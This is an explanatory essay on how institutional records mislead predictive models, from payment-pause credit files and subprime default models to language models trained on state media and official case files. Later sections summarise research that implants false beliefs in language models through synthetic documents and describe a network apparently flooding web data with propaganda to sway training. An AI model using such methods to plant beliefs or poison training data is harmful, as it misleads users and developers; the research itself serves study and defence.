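More than 2.2 million people lost over 100 points, and more than a million of them lost at least 150.

Defaults followed, since a federal student loan defaults after 270 days of missed payments. About 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.6 million more in the first quarter of 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Their average credit score had fallen from 567 to 476 by the end of 2025.

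The first wave seems to have passed. The New York Fed found that student debt was becoming seriously late at a rate of 16.19 percent in the last quarter of 2025, up from 0.70 percent a year earlier. Farrington (2026) reports in *New York Fed* that this rate had fallen to 7.72 percent by the third quarter of 2026, although the share of all student debt that was seriously late had reached 10.9 percent. About 7 million borrowers in SAVE, a repayment plan that ended after a court challenge, could add to the total once they have to pay again.

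A model trained on data from before and after early 2025 would learn that millions of borrowers suddenly fell behind on their payments, although many had already been behind for months. Los Angeles police records had a similar break when the department retrained its clerks and the number of recorded assaults rose.

### Training a model on files from the pause

Suppose a lender trains a model on 1,000 mortgage borrowers whose files show no late payments in 2020 and 2021. The label is whether each borrower became seriously late in the next two years, after the payment pauses had ended. The numbers are hypothetical, except that a third of the borrowers with a pause keep paying during it, in line with the New York Fed's finding.

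| Borrowers with no late payments on file | Number | Later seriously late | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 850 | 17 | 2% |
| Pause, but kept paying | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Pause, and stopped paying | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% |

If the model has only the payment history, it will predict a 3.9 percent risk for everyone. That is almost twice the true rate for people who had no pause and about a fifth of the rate for those who stopped paying.

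With the pause code added as an input, the model can give the first group its correct 2 percent. It gives the other 150 borrowers 14.7 percent, which is much closer to the correct rate for those who stopped paying but nearly four times the correct rate for those who didn't. The lender could separate these two groups by adding the Boston researchers' test of whether the balance fell.

Dropping every borrower who had a pause would be worse. The model would learn a risk of 2 percent from those who remained and predict 20 serious late payers among the next 1,000 similar borrowers, instead of 39. The labels would be selective, as when a lender has no repayment record for applicants it refused. It would be better to keep the borrowers and blank out only the paused months, counting them as neither paid nor missed. The model would then have to rely on earlier payments and other debts.

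None of this helps if the labels come from the pause period. Some student borrowers were already behind at the end of 2019. For the next 24 months, no federal student loan in the pause could be newly reported as late, whatever the borrower's circumstances. In the record equation, the recording rate d is zero for everyone, so a model trained on these outcomes would learn that being behind on a student loan carries no further risk. Adding a pause code to the inputs cannot restore the missing outcomes. The developer should drop those months from the labels and use an earlier or later period.

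### Whether scores still ranked borrowers

Credit scores still helped predict who would fall behind when the student loan pause ended. Borrowers with scores below 620 made up 56.6 percent of those newly late in early 2025 but only 28.3 percent of all student borrowers the year before, making them about three times as likely as other borrowers to be newly late. Other entries in the credit file probably helped keep the scores predictive. In March 2021, for example, people who had used mortgage forbearance were late on 5.8 percent of their other debts, excluding student loans, compared with about 2 percent for other mortgage borrowers.

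But 2.4 million of the newly late borrowers had scores of 620 or more, and many of them could have obtained new loans just before their scores fell sharply. The figures also do not compare the scores' accuracy with their accuracy before the pandemic. Even if the scores still ranked borrowers roughly correctly, a score of 575 in 2020 could carry more risk than the same score in 2019, because the pause had raised some borrowers' scores without their making any payments.

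An earlier disaster suggests that such a gap can take time to appear. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, Houston borrowers with a disaster code defaulted less often than others for a few months, then more often, according to a government study that FinRegLab cites.

The late marks that the student loan pause erased would have given limited warning of later defaults. Only about a quarter of the people who defaulted in late 2025 and early 2026 had been behind in 2019, and nearly half had no student loan at that time or no payment due. The payments that borrowers missed from October 2023 would probably have been a better warning, but the government kept them out of the files.

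### Relief for borrowers and information for lenders

The case for protection is strong. Losing a job in a lockdown did not make someone careless with money, but a late mark would have stayed on their credit report for years afterward. NCLC's *Protecting Credit Reports During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020) pointed out that people can also lose jobs and housing because of damaged credit. NCLC considered section 4021 far too weak because borrowers had to contact each lender separately, often spending hours on the phone, and those who fell behind before they got through kept the late mark. It expected people with limited English or no internet access to have particular trouble.

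This also causes label bias. Two people could lose the same income in the same week, and the one who got through to the lender would have a clean file while the other had a late payment. A model trained on these files would partly learn who was able to arrange a pause.

Two bills in Congress would have kept all negative information out of credit files for at least 120 days, without borrowers having to ask. Lenders objected that this would hide late payments unrelated to the pandemic and lead them to tighten credit for everyone. They also worried that model developers could not see how borrowers recovered.

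Lenders could have protected borrowers by reporting "no payment due", which is accurate and is not a late mark, instead of treating an excused payment as a real one. But the Great Lakes case suggests that an accurate entry might have lowered borrowers' scores under existing scoring models, and some lenders were already rejecting people with pause codes. Another option is to keep the codes for training and checking models but bar lenders from using them to judge applicants. In the worked example, everyone would still be assigned a risk of 3.9 percent, so borrowers who had paid throughout might pay somewhat more for credit to cover the risk of those who had not.

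## What mortgage lenders recorded and left out

The payment pauses of 2020 changed what "current" meant in a credit file. About twenty years earlier, US lenders changed how they chose borrowers, which altered what a credit score meant on a mortgage application even though the score itself stayed the same. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) traces this change in subprime mortgages, which went mostly to people with poor credit histories. A 2009 draft, which describes the tests in detail, covers home-purchase loans that lenders issued between 1997 and 2006 and then sold to investors.

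### Why lenders stopped asking questions

Lenders can use two kinds of information about an applicant. Hard information, such as a credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value), is easy to document and pass on. Soft information is what a loan officer learns but can't prove to an outsider, for example that the applicant may soon lose their job or that an appraiser has inflated the home's value. Collecting soft information takes staff time.

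A lender that keeps a loan bears the loss if the borrower defaults, so soft information is often worth the cost. If the lender plans to sell the loan, it has less reason to collect this information, because investors see the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio but not what the officer learned. A lender that discovers a likely defaulter can still make the loan and sell it for the same price as any other loan with those figures. Investors expect this and pay less for all such loans, so careful screening earns the lender nothing extra. The share of new subprime loans that lenders sold this way, known as securitization, rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

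Nobody recorded the soft information, so Rajan and colleagues looked at interest rates for signs that lenders had come to rely on it less. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006. Rates for people with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where an officer's judgement should matter most. If cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, rates at a given score should have spread out, because lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more.

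### A default model that stopped working

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability. It used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and amount of documentation to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. The researchers kept the formula fixed and applied it to loans from each later year.

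The predictions were too low every year, and the error grew. The model predicted that 6.1 percent of the loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did. For 2005 and 2006, the researchers also refitted the model on all earlier loans and then added house prices. The table shows how much each version underpredicted defaults, in percentage points.

| Loans issued in | Model from 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with house prices |
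|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The last version was a demanding test because it included the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. Falling prices evidently explain much of the failure in 2005 and 2006, but the errors for 2001 to 2004 hardly changed when the researchers added house prices.

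The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003, they were also larger for borrowers who gave little or no proof of income. Soft information should be most valuable for these groups. As a check, the researchers used the earliest loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before the surge in sales. The average error was close to zero.

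This pattern fits the explanation well, but the draft had no data on how many loans each lender sold. The draft also compared different years, so other changes in the same period could have contributed to the errors.

### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues describe the failure as an example of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. A model estimated from past data relies on people continuing to behave as they did when the data were produced. If they change their behaviour, the old relation between the data and the outcome may no longer hold.

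Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 20 of them would default. A loan officer makes enquiries, identifies 15 of the 20 and refuses them. Of the 85 people who get loans, five default, or about 6 percent. Later the lender stops making enquiries and accepts all 100, and 20 percent default. The scores and recorded defaults are correct in both periods. But a model trained on the first period will predict 6 percent in the second, because the data do not include the officer's work, which helped keep defaults low.

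Data from the second period would correct the model, but two-year default outcomes are not known until two years after the loans are made. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007, after the value of subprime securities had collapsed.

### Overstated incomes and hidden second loans

Some of the hard information was also false. Mian and Sufi (2017), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, compared the incomes on mortgage applications with two other sources. In one, a large household survey, the real income of people who had recently bought a home with a mortgage fell by more than 0.5 percent a year between 2000 and 2005, while on mortgage applications it rose by 3.7 percent a year.

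Across 3,014 zip codes, income on mortgage applications grew an average of two percentage points a year faster between 2002 and 2005 than the average income residents reported to the IRS. This is a gap in growth rates, so it does not show how many applications were false or which ones.

Mian and Sufi tested an innocent explanation for the tax comparison, that richer people were buying homes in poor neighbourhoods. They found that newcomers to the zip codes with the largest gaps did not have better credit scores than existing residents. The number of high earners there fell relative to other places, and defaults soared after 2005. The economists Adelino, Schoar and Severino had instead taken the application incomes at face value and concluded that lending had not shifted towards poorer buyers. Chicago Booth's *How Fraud Fueled the Housing Boom and Increased Poverty* adds that the two measures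 of income growth moved together from 1991 to 2007, except between 2002 and 2005, when they were unrelated for loans that did not have to meet the standards of the government-backed mortgage companies.

Fraud is therefore the more convincing explanation. It also fits the incentives that Rajan and colleagues describe, because a false income is most useful when the loan's eventual owner sees only the form. In Princeton SPIA's *How Income Fraud Made the Housing Bubble Worse* (2015), the two economists cite press reports that brokers overstated incomes on loans they meant to sell.

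Other false entries misstated how much of the home the borrower owned. Suppose a buyer takes out a $160,000 mortgage on a $200,000 house and borrows another $30,000 through a second loan. If the file leaves out the second loan, it shows a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent instead of 95 percent. If house prices fell 10 percent, the buyer would owe more than the house was worth, but based on the file, the buyer would still appear to have $20,000 of equity.

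Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what sellers told investors about mortgages with credit bureau records of the same loans. They looked for undisclosed second loans and for investment properties described as the borrower's own home. Between 7 and 14 percent of loans came with false information about the borrower's housing equity, and these loans defaulted 70 percent more often than similar ones. The false information probably entered late in the chain of sales, and it affected securities from all the reputable intermediaries.

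These errors were serious for investors but too rare to fully explain why the default model failed. If 10 percent of accurately reported loans default, and misrepresented loans make up 10 percent of the total and default 70 percent more often, the overall default rate is 10.7 percent. Actual defaults on the 2004 loans were more than double the prediction. Overstated incomes may account for some of the remaining gap, and a diligent loan officer might have caught them.

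### Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved

The subprime model was at least trained on loans with known outcomes. A lender that builds a model to screen applicants has no outcomes for the people it refused, a problem known as selective labels. Reject inference is the practice of estimating those missing outcomes. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions. The simplest trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label refused applicants as likely to repay or default, and then trains again on both groups.

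This can work if the lender based its decisions only on recorded information, but it fails if officers knew something that the file does not include. Suppose 200 applicants have identical files. Officers telephone the employers and learn that only 100 of the applicants have secure jobs. They accept those 100 and refuse the rest, without recording why.

| Group | Applicants | Would default | Default rate the model infers |
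|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, secure job | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Refused, insecure job | 100 | 40 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 50 | 10% |

The true rate for all 200 is 25 percent. Since the files are identical, the model has to assign the refused applicants the 10 percent it learned from the accepted ones. Training again on these estimates doubles the number of cases without adding information. In real lending, the unrecorded reason might be a court judgment that led an officer to overrule the score.

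*AI-BAAM* (2025) treated such guesses as evidence. It applied a model trained on approved Malaysian businesses to 264 refused applicants, rated 256 of them as high risk and none as low risk, and concluded that the refusals rested on genuine credit risk. But nobody had observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model's ratings are consistent with the lender's past decisions.

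Missing outcomes for refused applicants can leave the default rate for all applicants very uncertain. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those defaulted. If every refused applicant would have repaid, the default rate for all applicants would be 1.7 percent. If every one would have defaulted, it would be 61 percent. The paper argues that the data cannot identify the difference that reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, in which repeatedly retraining a model with such methods could raise its accuracy while its recall, here the share of actual defaulters it catches, collapsed.

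The loan amount on file may also mean different things for refused and approved applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from the online lender LendingClub, with 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 refused applications. The amount recorded for a refused application is what the applicant requested, but for an issued loan it may be a smaller sum that the credit department approved. A model trained on both as the same variable could treat an amount the lender reduced as the amount the applicant requested.

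### Lending to people the model would refuse

Lenders can solve this directly by approving some applicants at random, much as the IRS audits some tax returns at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those accepted in the usual way. If Monedo normally accepted about 30 percent of applicants, roughly in line with its history, these figures imply that about 78 percent of the people it refused would have fallen behind.

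The random sample also made it possible to test reject inference on the whole range of applicants. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the average share of bad loans if the lender accepts the safest-looking 20 to 40 percent of applicants.

| How the model treats refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among accepted |
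|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Counts all of them as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Labels them by predicted score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Reweights accepted applicants to resemble all applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Labels only a selected few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last method, the researchers' own, did best, but the gain was small, and they describe reject inference as a hard problem with modest potential. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so unrecorded judgement probably mattered less than it would at a bank where officers often override the score.

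Correcting the evaluation mattered more than correcting the training. When the researchers tested a model only on accepted applicants, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. They reduced this error to 0.01 by repeatedly simulating outcomes for refused applicants from existing scores and averaging the results. They estimated that better evaluation would earn the lender about $29 more per loan, compared with $3 for better training.

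Random approval is expensive when two-thirds of the borrowers fall behind, which may be why so few studies have such data. Researchers can instead look for times when lenders become less strict for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires US regulators to check whether banks serve poorer areas. Banks tend to lend more there just before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and three default, the default rate among people it would otherwise have refused is 30 percent.

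In the data on refinanced mortgages, 6.9 percent of these marginal borrowers who belonged to an ethnic or racial minority defaulted within two years, as did 6.3 percent of those who did not. They were riskier than the average borrower in their group, but more than nine in ten did not default. The method provides no information about applicants far below the cut-off, whom banks refuse even before an examination.

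### Thin files and noisy scores

Blattner and Nelson mainly asked whether credit scores are less informative for some groups than for others. They linked credit files for 50 million people to data on income, property and ethnicity, some of it estimated. Because refused applicants had no mortgage to default on, they checked whether these applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. This is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, but more than 90 percent of applicants had at least one other loan product.

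The scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, with AUCs 7 and 9 percent lower, respectively, than for other applicants. One reason was thin files, which contain few accounts or only a short history. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people with past defaults or without a mortgage on file. Such differences in the files explained about half the accuracy gap.

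A noisy credit score can lead lenders to reject reliable borrowers even if it is right on average. When a score is imprecise, a sensible lender gives it less weight and relies more on the average risk of similar applicants. If that average is too high for approval, a reliable applicant needs strong evidence to stand out, which a thin credit file doesn't provide.

Blattner and Nelson used an economic model of mortgage lending to estimate how imprecise credit scores affect approvals. Lenders approved about 35 percent of minority applicants and over 50 percent of others. In the model, making minority applicants' scores as precise as those of other applicants raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half the gap. Nearly half of this gain came from fewer mistaken refusals. For low-income applicants the rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also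 exposed risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The estimate for this group is also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker measured effect on lending to it. The calculation left differences in actual default risk unchanged, so it isolates the effect of poor information.

To find out whether a better algorithm would help, the researchers trained their own models, including machine-learning models with 219 variables, on data from 364,979 applicants. They tried a separate model for each group, then gave the groups equal weight in training. Neither changed the gap much. Two people who each have one credit card and a year of on-time payments may have identical files even though only one will default, and any algorithm would have to give them the same score. People without credit also have few chances to build a fuller file, so past refusals can make future ones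 more likely.

Some lenders look for other data on people with thin files, which can introduce a new proxy label. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) trains its model to predict whether people in East Africa have a bank account, as a stand-in for whether a lender should consider them. The paper acknowledges that this label does not measure loan default and that having an account depends partly on where banks have branches. A reliable borrower in a remote village could therefore get a low score. The paper leaves testing against actual loan outcomes to later work.

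### Machine-learning lenders

Machine learning can still improve credit decisions when the files contain enough information. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises earlier work by Fuster and colleagues on US mortgages. They found that machine learning predicts default better and expands credit overall, but can widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups.

An audit of a large US online lender unexpectedly found that Black borrowers and men had paid less than their risk implied, although the lender had aimed for relatively high returns from both groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019, for which software had made every decision on approval and price. It compared profits between groups, because loans should be about equally profitable if their prices reflect the borrowers' risk.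 Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, and those to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers between 8.3 and 8.8 percent. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent.

The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender to the inputs corrected both errors, but US law bars lenders from using them. Adding them would not solve the problem of thin files, because a lender that knows a group's average risk still does not know which members will repay. The profit figures also cover only people who received loans, so researchers cannot use them to check whether the lender refused the right applicants.

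## Language models and official documents

The models in the earlier cases each predicted one recorded outcome, such as a fraud label or a missed payment. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text instead. Their training data include news articles, court judgments and government web pages, where institutions present their own decisions and claims. People also give them official documents to summarise.

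### How predicting text differs from predicting a label

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. "Fraud" is one of thousands of possible continuations, and its probability depends on everything earlier in the document, including any sign of who wrote it.

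Suppose the training text contains 1,000 documents about benefit debts calculated from averaged income. The agency wrote 900 of them, and 90 percent of these treat the debt as real. The other 100 are tribunal rulings, and only 20 percent of these treat it as real. A model that fits this text well will usually continue an agency letter as if the debt were real, but not a ruling. It can therefore distinguish "the agency recorded a debt" from "the person owed money". A fraud model with a single label per case can't make that distinction.

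This ability does not determine what the model answers when someone asks whether such debts are real. If the prompt didn't indicate a writer, the best prediction would be the overall mix, 830 out of 1,000, mainly because the agency wrote more. Chatbots are not quite this simple, since developers also train them on examples of good answers, but an institution that publishes a lot could still influence their answers.

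### Models of life records

Some models process a person's records as if they were text. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, a 2023 preprint, describes life2vec, which researchers trained on labour and health data from Denmark's national statistics office. Each entry, such as a new job or a diagnosis, takes the place of a word, and the model uses the sequence to predict later outcomes, including early death. The statistics office allows only scientific use of the data.

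A newer language model, *LifeSentence* (2026), uses panel data, which follow the same people over many years. Given a person's history up to a random point, it predicts the next event and the person's age at the time. It got both right in 35.3 percent of cases, about three times the rate of the next-best deep-learning model. When it failed to predict a death, it nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis instead.

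Almost every death in a country like Denmark enters the register, but a diagnosis enters only if the person sees a doctor. In the record equation, the recording rate d is therefore close to 1 for deaths and lower for many illnesses, so a model may predict few illnesses for a person who avoids doctors. Register entries also give only the institution's account. They leave out the letter in which a patient disputes a diagnosis, so the model cannot learn from them that anyone disagreed.

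### State media in training data

The best evidence that an institution's wording can affect a model's answers concerns state media rather than administrative records. Governments produce both for their own purposes, and readers may take both as fact.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that distributes approved news. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24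 percent.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, presumably often without any mention of their source. A model can learn who tends to make a claim only if the text contains some sign of the writer.

The training data of commercial models are secret, so the researchers gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

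To test the effect of such text, researchers continued training Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

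Commercial models showed a pattern consistent with this. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, with the answers unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, but showed no preference on questions that did not concern China. Across 37 other countries, models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language than in English where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reported a similar audit of GPT-5.5 and found that the pattern persists in newer models.

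The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. People who live under a repressive government may write favourably about it for many reasons, including fear. The Llama experiment is causal, but it added the articles at the end of training, where they may have had more influence than they would among billions of other documents. Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have other explanations and argue that state influence best explains all of them together.

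Languages with little text online are more exposed to state media, which make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one team screened its Russian-language data for state propaganda, partly because Russian law suppresses other views on some topics. It also notes that a pro-Russian network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data. Filtering reduces the influence of the Russian state's claims, but the model may also learn less about what those claims are.

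### Training on documents that are false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model can learn from a document without accepting its content. They chose 24 false facts, ranging from plausible claims about recent events to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

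The researchers say a model believes a fact if it applies the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally much like a true statement. One false fact they tested was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, not 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the false temperature.

The trained models used most of the false facts in tasks like these. They usually maintained the facts through four rounds of debate with another model, and even after being told that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles. The absurd facts were less robust. Models that received a false fact only in the prompt also used it, but often gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later used extra training to strengthen the effect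 of prompted facts, but the models still gave them up when challenged repeatedly.

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents so that the claims came from well-known institutions, invented ones or no named source. This did not change how firmly the models believed the false claims. The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones.

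The models could understand the notices. When asked, they easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, but they did not apply this ability in training. One change that did prevent the false facts from taking hold was training the model on chats that instructed it to pretend the facts were true. Once the researchers removed the instructions, the model stopped treating the facts as true.

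"Fraud confirmed" is a plausible claim, so a heading such as "unverified" might not stop a model from learning it as fact. But models usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to adopt a false fact, far more than one person's case file contains, so the experiment is more relevant to official claims that appear on thousands of pages, such as a government's statement that its debt calculations are accurate. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones, and on some tests they adopted the false facts more readily. These results suggest that ordinary training does not guarantee that models learn which sources are reliable, though some training methods aim to teach this.

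### Which source a model prefers

Sources matter more when the documents are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, of an invented person, place or other entity. They measured the probability that each model assigned to each answer, first without sources and then with each table attributed to a source. For example, if a model assigned a date a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 60 percent when that date was attributed to a civil registry and the other date to a social media user, its preference for the registry would be 10 percentage points.

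The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This is a sensible rule for a date of birth, which a registry probably has right, but less so for a disputed debt, because the agency is a party to the dispute. Schuster and colleagues did not test such cases.

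Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse models' preference for claims from more credible sources. Officials often copy entries from one document to another, so a single finding may appear in a letter, a tax notice and a caseworker's summary. A model could treat these copies as three pieces of evidence.

Most of the models also chose an answer when they could have replied that the question was unanswerable. Llama 3.1 8B gave that option an average probability of 1.5 percent, although nothing in the unattributed tables showed which one was right. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4 percent, but 45.8 percent when the tables had sources. All 13 models are much weaker than the leading commercial models of late 2026.

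### Telling a belief from a fact

To summarise a file accurately, a model has to report a claim without endorsing or correcting it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested a basic form of this skill with questions such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false.

The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 percent to 64.4 percent when the user's belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. Models did better when the false belief was someone else's. Newer models were right 95 percent of the time in that case, compared with 62.6 percent when the false belief was the user's. For older models the figures were 79 and 52.5 percent. This is encouraging for case files,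 where the claim is usually an agency's.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found that models probably make these errors because they check whether the claim is true, which is not the question. They tested ten open models and varied the verb that introduced the claim. Accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I believe" and 50 points lower after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt". In about 43 percent of the reasoning they sampled, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, these responses were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the others.

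Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 percent for "believe" and similar verbs. The models could evidently do the task but often answered a different question. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed commercial models.

In research using stories and games, models have had mixed success at tracking what others believe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, by Trott, Taylor and colleagues, found that 34 percent of 41 open models were sensitive to what a character knew. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan actions that give someone a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above the human group, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 18 points below it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

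### When the prosecution writes the facts

Criminal cases can show whether models treat allegations as findings. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that models for predicting verdicts usually work from the prosecution's version of the facts. They assembled 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts to test models on acquittals. A model that other researchers had trained partly on artificial acquittals predicted guilt for 82.93 percent of the innocent defendants.

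Jeong and Lee's remedy has one language model play both judge and defence lawyer. As judge, it considers in turn whether the act was an offence, whether it was justified and whether the defendant was responsible. After each step, it looks for reasonable doubt as defence lawyer, then reconsiders its judgment. This reduced the rate of false guilty predictions on the Korean cases to 16.69 percent.

The added doubt had a cost. These are the results for a small open model on Chinese cases, some of which other researchers had rewritten to make the defendant innocent:

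| Method | Innocent people predicted guilty | Guilty people predicted innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | 53.21% | 3.93% |
| The same, with a defence lawyer | 10.71% | 33.93% |

The lawyer's effect on the total number of errors depends on how many defendants are innocent. If 50 out of 100 are innocent, errors fall from about 29 to 22, but if only 10 are, errors rise from about 9 to 32. A court might still prefer the lawyer, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. But Jeong and Lee acknowledge that the lawyer works mainly by moving the threshold for a guilty verdict, not by improving the reasoning.

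Police paperwork carries a similar risk. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that if officers' statements contain language that blames victims, a model that drafts reports could repeat it.

### One case file, four summaries

Imagine an unemployment file with the entry "overpayment, fraud confirmed". As with Michigan's MiDAS, software averaged the claimant's quarterly wages and recorded fraud when she did not answer a questionnaire. A processing log in the file describes both steps. A caseworker asks a language model for a summary, and it could write any of these:

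| Summary | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|
| "She was overpaid and committed fraud." | Very quick to read, but presents the agency's finding as fact |
| "The agency recorded an overpayment and marked fraud as confirmed." | A few more words, and no explanation of how the agency reached its finding |
| "The agency's software calculated an overpayment by averaging her quarterly wages. It marked fraud as confirmed because she did not answer a questionnaire." | More to read, and the reader has to know why these rules are unreliable |
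| The same, followed by: "Weekly payroll records would show whether she was overpaid. Fraud would also require evidence of intent. The file contains neither." | The longest to read, and the case may have to wait for the missing evidence |

Most of MiDAS's automated fraud findings were wrong, so the first summary would usually have misled the caseworker. The second would have been accurate every time, though "confirmed" might still suggest that a person had checked the case. The longer summaries don't suggest this. If each takes 30 seconds longer to read, a caseworker with 60 files a day spends an extra half hour reading.

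A model can write the longer summaries only if it has the processing log. Without the log, it might guess the rule from similar cases in its training data and add a new false statement to the file. The model would do better to write that the file does not show how the agency confirmed the fraud. Replacing "confirmed" with "alleged" would also be inaccurate, because the agency did make a finding. If the caseworker saves the summary, the next official may read it instead of the log.

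### How much to doubt an official record

Language models have good reasons to defer to official records. Most entries about births, addresses or payments are probably right, and a model that questions them may replace an official's knowledge with a worse guess. Deference also makes a model's output more predictable, because the same file should produce much the same summary each time. Nguyen and Salim's results show how a model can go wrong when it checks a claim it only had to report.

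Doubting every record is not very informative either. If two out of 100 records are wrong and the model attaches the same warning to all 100, the reader still doesn't know which two to check. Readers may learn to ignore the warning, or they may distrust the 98 sound records. Such distrust could do harm if it spread to vaccine advice or election results. Waight and colleagues also looked briefly at vaccine schedules and found signs that public health agencies influence models' answers, which probably benefits most users.

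The argument against deferring to official records is that errors are often concentrated in particular systems. A model that deferred to Robodebt's records would have told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed money the government had no right to claim.

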